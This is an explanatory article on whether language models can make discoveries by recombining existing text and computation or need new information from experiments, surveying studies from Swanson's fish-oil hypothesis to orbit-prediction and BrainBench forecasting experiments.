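# Recombining existing knowledge versus gaining new information from the environment

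## Three ways to learn something new

Broadly, people add to their knowledge either by working from what somebody has already written down or measured, or by acting on the world and observing the result. Most research does both. The difference now matters in practice because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn chiefly by predicting text that people have already written. Researchers disagree about how much such a system could discover by reading and reasoning alone, and about what it would gain from a proof checker, a simulator or a laboratory.

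### Recombination, computation and interaction

Consider three questions that a researcher might face.

In the early 1980s, no publication had proposed that dietary fish oil might help people with Raynaud's disease, whose fingers lose circulation in the cold. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, arrived at the idea by bringing together two groups of medical articles. He recalled in a letter, *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), that the two groups were unconnected but together implied that the oil might benefit these patients.

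The definition of a prime and the rules of arithmetic already determine whether a particular two-hundred-digit number is prime. Someone who doesn't know the answer can find it with a long enough calculation, without any new information.

Reading could not settle whether fish oil helps. Somebody had to give it to patients and record what happened, and researchers at Albany Medical College later did so in a controlled trial with 32 people.

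Swanson used *recombination*, which means producing something new by joining known parts in a way that the record does not contain. The record is everything already written down or measured that a learner can draw on. *Computation* means working out what follows from rules and statements one already has. *Interaction* means acting on an environment, which is anything that responds to a learner's actions with results the learner did not compute from the record. The three overlap in practice, so each label marks where the main difficulty lies. Swanson, for example, also had to draw an inference from what he read, which is a small computation.

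A finding can be new to everyone and still carry no new information about the world. Suppose a statement *s* follows from the axioms and data *K* that a learner already has. An ideal reasoner then gives it probability P(*s* | *K*) = 1, so learning it yields −log₂ 1 = 0 bits, where a bit is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. People are far from ideal reasoners, so a theorem can surprise them and be very useful, but it doesn't rule out any state of the world that their premises left open.

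An experiment does rule out some hypotheses. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task simple enough to count the bits of information each test provides. Four objects lie beside a machine. Some of them are "nexioms", an invented word, and the machine switches on either when any nexiom is on it or only when all of them are. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. If N₁ hypotheses fit the evidence before a test and N₂ fit it afterwards, the test yields log₂(N₁/N₂) bits. Going from 32 hypotheses to 16 yields one bit, and going from 32 to one yields five. None of these five bits can be found in a library, because nobody has written about this machine's wiring.

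The fish-oil case involves both kinds of novelty. Swanson's hypothesis was new to medicine, although the evidence supporting it had already been published. The trial then produced a result that was not in the existing literature in any form.

### What "a language model" can mean

Claims about what language models can discover often concern different systems under one name, so it helps to know how developers build them.

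Training starts with a very large body of text, cut into short pieces called tokens. A neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, takes in the tokens up to some point and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. Repeating this across the whole body of text produces a text-trained model. The text was complete before training began, so during this stage the model never acts on anything or receives a result.

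Developers then usually add other methods, such as reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure rates the system's own attempts and training makes the better ones more likely. The score may come from human raters or from a verifier, a procedure that determines whether a proposed answer is right, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Developers may also run the model in a loop in which it chooses actions and receives their results. The model and loop together are called an agent.

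| Addition | What comes back to the system | What this opens up |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | People's opinions of its answers | Mostly a better fit to what the raters already believe |
| Verifier | Whether a proof or program is correct | Computation, with errors filtered out |
| Search and code tools | Documents outside the training text; the output of programs | Recombination and computation on a larger scale |
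| Simulator | Consequences of the rules its builders wrote | Computation, informative about the world only as far as those rules are accurate |
| Laboratory or sensors | Measurements | Interaction |

The claim that language models only recombine text might therefore be true of a system at the top of this table but false of one at the bottom, even if both contain the same network.

### The case for experience

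*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver and Richard Sutton, is the best-known statement that text is not enough. Sutton is a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Silver, his former doctoral student, led reinforcement learning work at Google DeepMind.

They argue that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent standard, but that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong system. They add that human data cannot capture new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs, because these lie beyond present human understanding. Generating artificial data by a fixed procedure helps only temporarily, because an improving system outgrows the procedure. They think the system therefore needs data that improves along with it, which only its own interactions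 with an environment can provide.

They ask for four changes. Agents should learn from streams of experience lasting months or years, whereas present systems mostly handle short conversations and carry little over from one to the next. Agents should also act through software and instruments, for instance by operating a telescope or a robotic arm. Their rewards should come from the environment. Finally, they should plan with a model of how their actions change the world, so they don't have to copy human chains of reasoning.

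Much of Silver and Sutton's argument depends on their demand that rewards be grounded, meaning that they come from the consequences of an action. If someone eats a cake and reports how it tasted, that report is a grounded reward. An expert's rating of the recipe is not, because it reflects only how the expert expects the cake to turn out. They argue that a system trained on ratings like the expert's cannot find strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. On this view, human reports can serve as rewards if people make them after experiencing the result.

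They also argue that a system that had learned to reason from the texts of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained a thousand years ago in terms of God, and one trained 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. They say that people got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results, and that a system without this contact with the world becomes an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

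Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made a similar claim about the supply of data. He was already talking of "peak data" in 2024, according to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*. Silver and Sutton also say that progress from human data is demonstrably slowing, but they cite no measurement of the slowdown.

Silver and Sutton's leading example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started from about a hundred thousand human-written proofs, generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning against a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is strong evidence that a system can go beyond the human examples it began with. In the terms used above, though, AlphaProof's learning is computation, because the checker applies fixed rules and provides no information about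 the world. The same is true of AlphaZero, which found new strategies in chess and Go by playing against itself. Silver and Sutton concede that agents of that older type never moved from closed simulations to open-ended reality. The essay's evidence therefore supports learning from a verifier, but its largest claims, about science and medicine, are forecasts about learning from interaction with the world.

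It also leaves open whether learners must gather the evidence themselves. Physicists overturned old theories with experiments, but most physicists learned of the results by reading. In the nexiom study, Samiei and colleagues had 102 adults choose their own tests and 102 others watch those same tests and outcomes. When all the nexioms had to be present, 69% of those who chose the tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group proposed tests but saw the outcomes of someone else's, and 12% of them succeeded. People seem to find a test's result easier to use when they chose the test. It is much less clear whether this applies to models, which did not consistently gain from choosing their own tests in the same study.

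### Transmission and truth

The Berkeley psychologists Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) reach a related position from research on children. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, they class language models with writing, print and libraries as "cultural technologies", which give people access to what others know. Such a technology can pass on a belief faithfully whether or not it is true, whereas new evidence from the world can overturn the results of perception, causal learning and theory-building. Children do much of this learning by acting on things and seeing what happens. The psychologists argue that nothing in a language model's training serves that function.

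They tie this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Interpolation is predicting a new case from known cases that surround or resemble it, while extrapolation is predicting a case outside the range or kind of the known ones. They accept that models can do a good deal of interpolation, and they count real innovation as extrapolation.

The researchers tested the idea with a puzzle in which someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object usually associated with a compass, but the teapot can be used to draw a circle. Children aged three to seven picked the useful object 85.2% of the time and adults 95.7%. GPT-4 picked it 75.9% of the time, GPT-3.5-turbo 58.9%, and an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, only 8.9%. Random guessing would have scored about 33%, so text-davinci-003 was making a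 systematic error, presumably choosing the associated object. When asked which object went best with the compass, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, about the same as adults.

These results are now out of date. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, pointed out that the gap between adults and children in the 2023 scores was wider than the gap between children and GPT-4, and nobody had concluded that children cannot innovate. They wrote 20 new problems, so that none could have been in a model's training data, and included two misleading associated objects in each. When told to assess each object before choosing, GPT-4o scored 85%, less than a percentage point below the human average. With nine options instead of four, people scored 79% and GPT-4o, without that instruction, scored 71%.

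In one item, the task was to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife, and the right answer was a ruler. People got it right 80% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did very poorly and kept choosing the peeler, with the explanation that a ruler is not sharp. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that one may need to have handled such things to know that a thin, hard edge will cut soft food. This is only one item, but it shows what a gap in the record might look like.

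The tool puzzle tested recombination. Text already contains the facts that teapots have round bottoms and that tracing an edge copies its shape, and no model had to find out anything by acting. Another of the Berkeley group's tasks comes closer to testing whether a learner can gain new information from the environment. It uses a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up for some blocks or combinations of blocks and was the predecessor of the nexiom machine. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by playing with the detector. ChatGPT and two Google models, PaLM and LaMDA, received the children's observations in words and failed to infer the rule.

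Those models are old as well. In the nexiom study, where the systems chose their own tests, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials when all nexioms were needed and in all 24 when any one would do. The adults succeeded in 34 of 51 and 48 of 51. The other five models did worse than the adults on the harder rule, and the weakest, deepseek-chat, solved it once in 24 attempts. So at least one model can now extract information from an unfamiliar environment, though one with 32 hypotheses is much simpler than a research problem.

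Gopnik has kept to her view, restating it for a wider scientific audience in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), which she wrote with the political scientist Henry Farrell, the sociologist James Evans and others. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen pressed her on it in *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, an episode of Conversations with Tyler. He said that newer "reasoning" models prove theorems, produce minor discoveries that were not previously online, and beat most economists on problems he has just made up. Gopnik answered that these systems reproduce patterns of reasoning found in text, and that she would be impressed if they designed experiments that revealed something about the world that the people around them did not know. Cowen's examples are mostly recombination and computation, while Gopnik's standard is interaction,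 so both could be right on their own terms.

### The case for the record

The opposing view is older than language models. It starts from the premise that the written record already contains a great deal of interaction with the world. Every results section in a scientific journal reports what happened when somebody intervened in something. A reader who could take in all of them would have the results of more experiments than any person or laboratory could run, and nobody has yet worked out everything those results imply together.

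Swanson named this idea "undiscovered public knowledge". Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, call two literatures complementary if together they reveal something of scientific interest that neither shows alone. The most promising pairs are those whose articles never cite each other, because it is then quite possible that nobody has made the connection. Davies, in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (1989), lists the forms that undiscovered public knowledge may take, including a conclusion that nobody has drawn from two or more published premises and a hidden refutation of a hypothesis. An essay for the OECD, co-written by Smalheiser, describes a similar case in which one article raises a hypothesis and another happens to test it, but nobody knows that the two are related.

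On this view, Silver and Sutton's premise that breakthroughs lie outside human data is ambiguous, because a breakthrough that appears in no text can still follow from several texts combined.

The way text-trained models learn gives the view some support. A network that predicts the results section of a paper is penalized less for forecasting the actual result than for producing a merely plausible one, so in principle training rewards predicting more than the writers could have. But rewarding a prediction does not make it feasible. For example, text on the internet includes cryptographic hashes, which are scrambled fingerprints of messages, followed by the messages themselves, and predicting those messages would mean breaking the code.

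Defenders of the existing record do not claim that it is always enough. Davies says that the information needed for an inference is often missing and that someone must gather it by experiment or survey. Swanson's hypothesis, too, was tested in a clinic. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), however, observes that chaining familiar facts into a correct new one is not especially hard. It is harder to find one that matters, which researchers judge partly by taste and fashion. As of June 2025, the commentary's author knew of no case in which a language model had made a new conceptual discovery from its reading comparable to Kekulé's ring structure for benzene.

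### What the dispute turns on

Some of the disagreement goes away once each side says which system it means and which kind of novelty. The rest depends on questions like these:

- When a trained network handles a case it has never met, how far from its training examples can that case lie?
- How much does the existing record imply that nobody has noticed, and can a machine tell the valuable implications from the trivial ones?
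- How far can proof and search go when a verifier is available but no new observations are?
- Which questions would stay open even for a perfect reasoner with the whole record, because different answers fit it equally well?
- Where an experiment is unavoidable, how many experiments can good background knowledge save?
- Can a system trained on text propose a theory built from quantities that no text mentions, or does that step itself require contact with the world?
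- Given a simulator or a laboratory, do present models choose informative tests, and do they change their conclusions when the results go against them?

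## How a trained network interpolates and recombines

Suppose a learner receives the whole numbers from 0 to 10, each paired with its square, and must predict the value paired with a new number. A simple method is to average the squares of the two nearest numbers in the examples. For 4.5, this gives the average of 16 and 25, or 20.5, which is close to the true value of 20.25. For 20, it gives the average of 81 and 100, or 90.5, but the true value is 400. No average of these squares can exceed 100, the largest of them. A learner that had found the rule y = x² would get 400 from the same eleven examples.

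Other formulas fit the examples just as well. One is y = x² + x(x − 1)(x − 2)…(x − 10), because the long product is zero at every whole number from 0 to 10. At 20 this formula gives about 6.7 trillion. A learner's predictions far from its examples therefore depend on which formulas it tends to learn, a tendency that researchers call its inductive bias. Much of the argument over what neural networks can discover is about whether their inductive bias is closer to averaging or to finding rules.

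### Inside and outside the training data

People often say that networks "only interpolate". Strictly defined, a network interpolates when it makes a prediction for a new case inside the convex hull of its training cases, and extrapolates when the case is outside the hull. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training cases, Σ wᵢxᵢ, where no weight wᵢ is negative and the weights add up to 1. For numbers on a line, the hull is the range from the smallest to the largest. For dots on paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

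By this definition, modern networks hardly ever interpolate, as *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argued. An image has one dimension for each pixel value, and in high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already given this concentration near the boundary as the reason a new point usually falls outside the hull of the points already collected.

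Balestriero and his co-authors cite a theorem about N points drawn at random from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the chance that the next point falls inside the hull of the first N goes to 1 when N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 when N is below it. For 100 dimensions, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. CIFAR, a standard collection of small color photographs, has 3,072 dimensions but only 50,000 training images. Photographs aren't random points in a ball, so the researchers also checked real image collections and found that the share of test images inside the hull shrank exponentially as they included more pixels.

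A new image can fall outside every weighted average of the training images, even though real images vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests. For example, a single number, the angle, fixes any point on a circle, yet no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. A network trained on the points at every whole degree and tested on those at the half degrees would therefore be extrapolating in the strict sense, although every test point has a close neighbor on either side.

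François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles for testing abstract reasoning, argues that the relevant interpolation happens in a space the network has learned. The network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that gives its position in this space, and similar inputs end up close together. Averaging two handwritten digits pixel by pixel usually produces a smudge, but a path between them through the learned space can pass through a series of legible digits.

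Balestriero and colleagues anticipated a version of this reply. They took the embeddings of a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and kept only some of the 512 numbers in each. When they kept ten numbers, 90% of the test photographs fell inside the hull of the training photographs, but when they kept thirty, only 1% did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) reports that classifying images requires extrapolation, though to a limited extent, even in a learned space of 64 dimensions. These results refute the reply if interpolation means staying inside a hull, but they don't refute Chollet's version, which concerns movement along a curved surface, where a half degree clearly lies between its neighbors.

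His version is also hard to test, because we can observe the learned surface only through the network's behavior. If we take every success as evidence that a case was close to the training data in the learned space, and every failure as evidence that it was far away, no result could count against the claim.

So the claim that a modern network "only interpolates" is false in the strict sense for almost any photograph or paragraph it is given. The claim may well be true in the looser sense, but it doesn't limit what a network can do unless someone specifies the space in advance. It also doesn't imply that a network's outputs look like its training examples.

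### How an image model assembles new pictures

Diffusion models, which many image generators use, often produce pictures unlike anything in their training set. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) explains how one simple family of these models does this.

Training starts by spoiling pictures. The procedure repeatedly shrinks the pixel values of a training image and adds random noise until only noise remains, and the network learns to reverse this. At each step of the reversal it needs to know in which direction to nudge the noisy picture *z* so that it becomes more probable. If *a* is the amount of shrinking so far, the exactly correct nudge is

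s(*z*) = Σ Wᵢ(*z*) · (*a*xᵢ − *z*) / (1 − *a*²),

where the sum runs over the training images xᵢ and Wᵢ(*z*) is the probability that *z* began as image xᵢ. In other words, every training image pulls the noisy picture towards itself, and the likeliest source pulls hardest. As the picture moves towards one image, that image becomes a still likelier source and pulls harder, until the others no longer matter. The process ends exactly on a training image.

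A network that learned its task perfectly could therefore only reproduce its training set. Anything original in its output must come from its failure to learn the ideal nudge, and the theory explains why this failure produces sensible pictures.

The networks are convolutional, so they adjust each pixel using only a small window around it, and they apply the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best possible nudge under these limits. The formula has the same form as before, but its probabilities now apply to small patches. For each pixel, they measure how likely each patch in the training images is to be the source of the surrounding window, regardless of where the patch lies in its image. Two distant parts of the picture can therefore draw on patches from different training images. In the finished picture, each pixel has the value at the center of the training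 patch that best matches its surroundings. Kamb and Ganguli call the result a locally consistent patch mosaic.

The smallest example has two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels. A finished picture can be any pattern in which each pixel has the majority color of its own window. Stripes two pixels wide qualify, as do many irregular blotches, and the number of possible patterns grows exponentially with the size of the picture. The weighted averages of the two training images are all uniform shades from black to white, so every pattern containing both colors lies outside the convex hull. Producing such a pattern is extrapolation by the strict definition, even though the process uses only black patches and white patches.

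To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave the same starting noise to their formula and to trained networks of two common designs, using small pictures of digits, clothes, objects and faces. They had first set the formula's window size at each stage to match the networks, whose windows shrink as the picture takes shape. The median r² between the formula's pictures and the networks' pictures ranged from about 0.89 to 0.96, depending on the network and the type of picture, where 1 is a perfect match. This is unusually strong evidence because the theory predicts individual pictures, not just averages.

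The trained networks sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula also predicts these mistakes, producing the same images from the same noise. Late in the process the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so each region turns into a leg or a sleeve without any information about how many there already are.

Larger image generators usually add attention, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture affect one another. When tested against a network with attention, the unchanged formula reached a median r² of only 0.77, compared with 0.48 for a formula that only memorizes. The network often seemed to have formed a coherent object from the predicted mosaic. No one has yet extended the theory to explain that step, and the theory does not directly cover text.

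### Combining skills in language

No equally exact theory predicts the sentences of a language model. The main argument that they aren't recalled is a matter of counting.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) starts from a list of N skills, such as using a metaphor or making a particular kind of argument, then repeatedly picks k of them at random and asks a model for a short text that uses them all. The number of possible sets grows roughly as N to the power k. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 8 × 10¹² sets of five. Even at 50 tokens per example, a corpus would need about 400 trillion tokens to illustrate each set once, while the largest disclosed training sets run to tens of trillions. A model that succeeds on randomly chosen sets must therefore be producing many combinations that were absent from its training data.

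GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills, which Yu and his co-authors took as a sign that it was combining skills in ways absent from its training text. In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), smaller models trained on texts that combined two or three skills also improved at combining four or five.

The idea behind the test comes from Arora and Goyal's *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023). They assume that each piece of text draws on a few skills chosen at random. Under this assumption, when a bigger model predicts text better on average, the improvement must be spread across both individual skills and their combinations. They conclude that a model should get better at combining skills at about the same rate as it gets better at single skills, even if the training text illustrates few of the combinations. The assumption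 of randomness is the weak point, because real writers use skills in habitual groups. A model could therefore improve a great deal on average while remaining poor at unusual combinations.

Success on Skill-Mix is good evidence of recombination, but of a fairly easy kind. The counting argument shows that the whole set of skills is new, but 1,000 skills form only 499,500 pairs, and a large corpus can illustrate every pair many times. A writer can also put a metaphor in one sentence and a syllogism in the next without making them work together. Deciding whether a text uses a skill takes judgment, which Yu and colleagues left largely to other language models.

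Recombination seems harder when the parts affect one another. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models on simulated scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. They chose the four from eight kinds of object, which makes 70 possible sets, and kept ten sets for testing. Six training sets were enough to show every pair of objects interacting, but after training on those six, the largest model produced videos of the test sets that people judged physically implausible 67% of the time. The rate fell to 18% with 30 training sets and 10% with 60.

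Seeing every pair was not enough. The researchers conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations as well as the amount of data. Their experiment can't fully separate the two, because each additional set also added 100,000 videos. Model size matters too, since a smaller model trained on all 60 sets still failed 24% of the time.

### Physical laws in video

Kang and colleagues also tested extrapolation directly, in scenes simple enough to measure. In the simplest, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model receives three frames, enough to work out the speed, and has to generate the rest. The best model's average velocity error was 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range, barely above the 0.010 that came from the measuring method itself, and 0.427 outside that range.

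More data and larger models did not close the gap. One model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after three million. The rule "keep moving at the same speed" would have worked at any speed, so the models had evidently learned something else.

Further tests suggest that it was closer to the averaging method in the squares example. When the training videos contained only very slow and very fast balls, a medium-speed ball tended to drift towards one of those speeds. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction, presumably because a fast ball going the other way was the nearest match. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball into a square as soon as the supplied frames ended. It made this kind of substitution in all 1,400 test cases. When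 attributes conflicted, the models generally kept color over size, size over velocity, and velocity over shape.

Kang and his co-authors left square holes in the training range of starting velocities for two colliding balls. Errors inside the holes were about as small as usual, but errors beyond the outer edge of the range were large. The convex hull therefore predicts success here if it is drawn around the two velocities that govern the outcome rather than around thousands of pixel values. This makes something like Chollet's claim testable, because the researchers picked the variables before they saw the results. Being inside the hull still doesn't guarantee success, as the drifting medium-speed balls show, because the training cases also have to be dense enough.

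These were small models trained only on cartoon-like scenes, the largest with under half a billion adjustable numbers, but more recent systems have related problems. The benchmark *Apple-π* (July 2026) finds that video models do worse when a scene involves several physical laws in succession than when it involves one. The models often fail to use the position and speed that result from one law as the starting point for the next. They also do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws. The survey *World Models* (June 2026) concludes that current video models capture regularities that go along with physics but do not enforce its laws. It leaves open whether training on more video could fix this or whether a system has to intervene in the world.

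### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict almost perfectly without having found the law behind its data. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to cannonballs and tides. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned Newton's law.

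Researchers simulated ten million sequences of planets moving around suns and trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next position. On solar systems that were not in its training data, its R² was above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, supplying the true force for 1% of the points in our own solar system. Its force predictions were poor, although a network that had organized its predictions around masses, distances and velocities should have needed very little help with this task, because the force follows from them by a short formula.

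The researchers used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to see which law the network's predictions followed instead. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The network's force predictions yielded a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, such as cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When the researchers gave a simple comparison model the true masses and positions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

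In the formula test, Vafa and his co-authors supplied two known forces for each system. This kept the test fair by making up for the planet's mass, which the network couldn't have inferred because a light planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a nonsensical law.

Their results for the board game Othello suggest an explanation. Networks trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When the researchers trained them further to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong but frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. Predicting the next move requires knowing only part of the board, and the networks seem to have learned roughly that part. On a measure of whether a network treats two move lists alike when they lead to the same board, the trained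 transformer scored 0.703 and an untrained one scored 0.708.

The study shows what these networks had learned but doesn't establish what networks can learn. Vafa made this distinction in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), saying the team was asking only whether models had made the leap so far.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton* (February 2026), blaming specific design choices. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token with random starting values, so neighboring bins started out no more related than distant ones. Liu's team found that the trained network had only partly learned which bins were near each other. Without accurate positions, it could hardly compute distances or forces.

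They replaced the bins with ordinary coordinates and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. Their network then predicted orbits well but still did not learn Newton's law. It was fitting Kepler's curves instead, and its internal numbers matched the dimensions of the ellipse (R² of about 0.998) better than they matched the force (about 0.9). The pattern reversed only when they restricted the network to the two most recent positions, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

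The restriction works because, over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus the acceleration times Δt². To predict accurately, a network given only two positions has to compute something equivalent to the acceleration, which gives it the force. A network given a hundred positions can continue the curve instead. It also made better long-range predictions, so training for accuracy alone would have favored this Keplerian method.

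This reply shows that the failure isn't built into transformers, but it is weaker evidence that they can discover laws. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equations, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it, a limitation they acknowledge. All their planets also orbit a sun of the same mass. In the original study the sun's mass varied, and two positions would not reveal it. They also did not test whether the network could use the law in a new task, as the original study did.

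None of these networks were trained on physics texts, whereas a text-trained model can state Newton's law because textbooks contain it. The orbit experiments are relevant to laws that nobody has written down, for which a model would have only the measurements and its inductive bias.

### Models as maps of known data

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that a language model learns a structured map of its training data, according to gentic.news' *Columbia Prof*, which relays a commentator's summary of one of his posts. In his view, the model writes code and summarizes literature well because it can move around this map and join distant places on it. He thinks a real discovery requires a new map and that present models cannot make one.

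Misra has also written technical papers with Naman Agarwal and Siddhartha Dalal, including *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) and *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025). These papers examine how transformers come to perform Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities as evidence arrives. This work could explain how a model operates within the body of knowledge it learned in training, but the claim that it can never create a new one needs a separate argument.

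The experiments with video and orbits support part of what Misra says. Networks failed outside the range of their training data, and extra data of the same kind did not help. But the patch theory shows that joining known pieces can produce results far from every known example, so the limit on what a network can produce may be much further out than the word "known" suggests. The orbit dispute also shows that what a network learns depends on its design, since the same data produced ellipses in one network and forces in another. People made that design change, and they already knew which result they wanted.

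## True statements that the record implies but does not contain

Swanson's hypothesis about fish oil and Raynaud's disease is the classic example of a statement that published work implied but did not contain.

### Joining two literatures

By 1986, some medical articles had reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily and makes platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, less likely to clump. Others had reported that people with Raynaud's tend to have thicker blood and platelets that clump more readily. Swanson combined these findings and published the hypothesis that year that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

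Researchers now call this method literature-based discovery. In its simplest form, someone finds a link between A and B in one set of articles and a link between B and C in another, then proposes a link between A and C. Here A is fish oil, B is the state of the blood and C is Raynaud's. A computer can run the same search. It lists everything that articles mention together with C, then everything they mention together with the items on that list, and removes whatever already appears with C. The remaining list is usually very long. If articles connect a disease with 100 bodily changes, and each change with 100 substances, there are 10,000 chains to consider.

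Such a chain doesn't prove its conclusion. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing it, in which case thinning the blood would not help. Fish oil might also change the blood too little to matter, or have another effect that cancels the benefit.

The trial at Albany Medical College addressed these doubts by measuring the outcome directly. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports that patients took 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil, and neither they nor the researchers knew which. The researchers then exposed them to cold and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks.

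The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, not secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another disease such as scleroderma. Among primary patients who had an attack in the first cold test, five of the 11 on fish oil had none when retested at six or 12 weeks, compared with one of the nine on olive oil. The trial was small and the statistical evidence was modest, so even the finding about who benefits needed further testing.

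### Ranking materials from abstracts

Swanson had to notice the connection himself. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) automated a similar step in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*. They trained a small network on the abstracts of materials science papers to assign each word a vector, called an embedding, with similar vectors for words that occur in similar contexts. The vector for a compound can therefore be close to the vector for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity, even if no abstract mentions the two together. The shared contexts link the compound to the property, as the blood changes linked the two subjects Swanson connected.

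The researchers ranked compounds by how close their vectors were to the vector for "thermoelectric". To test the ranking, they trained on abstracts published before a chosen year and compared the results with later research. Among compounds that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics, the top-ranked ones were about eight times as likely as randomly chosen ones to be studied for this purpose over the next five years.

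This is good evidence that abstracts contain unstated connections that a simple program can find. It is weaker evidence about the materials themselves, because a compound that scientists judge promising enough to study may still perform badly. The program may have partly predicted which compounds scientists would think of next. Nevertheless, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), comparing predictions with later findings has become the standard way to test for discovery without a laboratory.

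### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models allow a more direct test, in which they forecast the results of experiments. A good enough reader should be able to forecast a result that the record already implies, but can only guess when several results fit the record equally well. Forecasting scores therefore roughly measure how much of a new result the record already implied, provided the model has not seen the answer.

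The best-known test is BrainBench. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and wrote a second version of each with a different but coherent result. Test-takers had to pick the real one. The researchers counted a language model's choice as the version whose text it predicted better. The models averaged 81.4% on the 200 pairs, while 171 neuroscience experts averaged 63.4%, where chance was 50%. The experts' accuracy rose only to 66.2% on the items they knew most about. A model with extra training on neuroscience articles reached 86%, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes*.

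Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had memorized the test abstracts. A model predicts a memorized passage well even when ordinary compression software can't shrink it much. They found this pattern for the Gettysburg Address but not for the abstracts. The check isn't very sensitive, though, because articles known to be in some models' training data looked much the same as articles known to be absent. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, even though the early ones were more likely to have circulated as drafts, which is some further evidence against memorization.

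A different problem is that scientists write the background of an abstract after they know the result, and may frame it to lead up to that result. The models did much worse when they saw only the sentences that differed, so they were using the background and methods as well. A forecaster working before the experiment would not have a background written with hindsight. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, so a high score doesn't show that a model reasons from methods to results as a scientist would.

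Social science has produced the closest match between forecasts and results. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments that measured how changes in wording or information shifted the answers of representative samples of Americans. They asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants and calculated 476 effects from its responses. These effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, out of a maximum of 1, and the model did at least as well as human forecasters.

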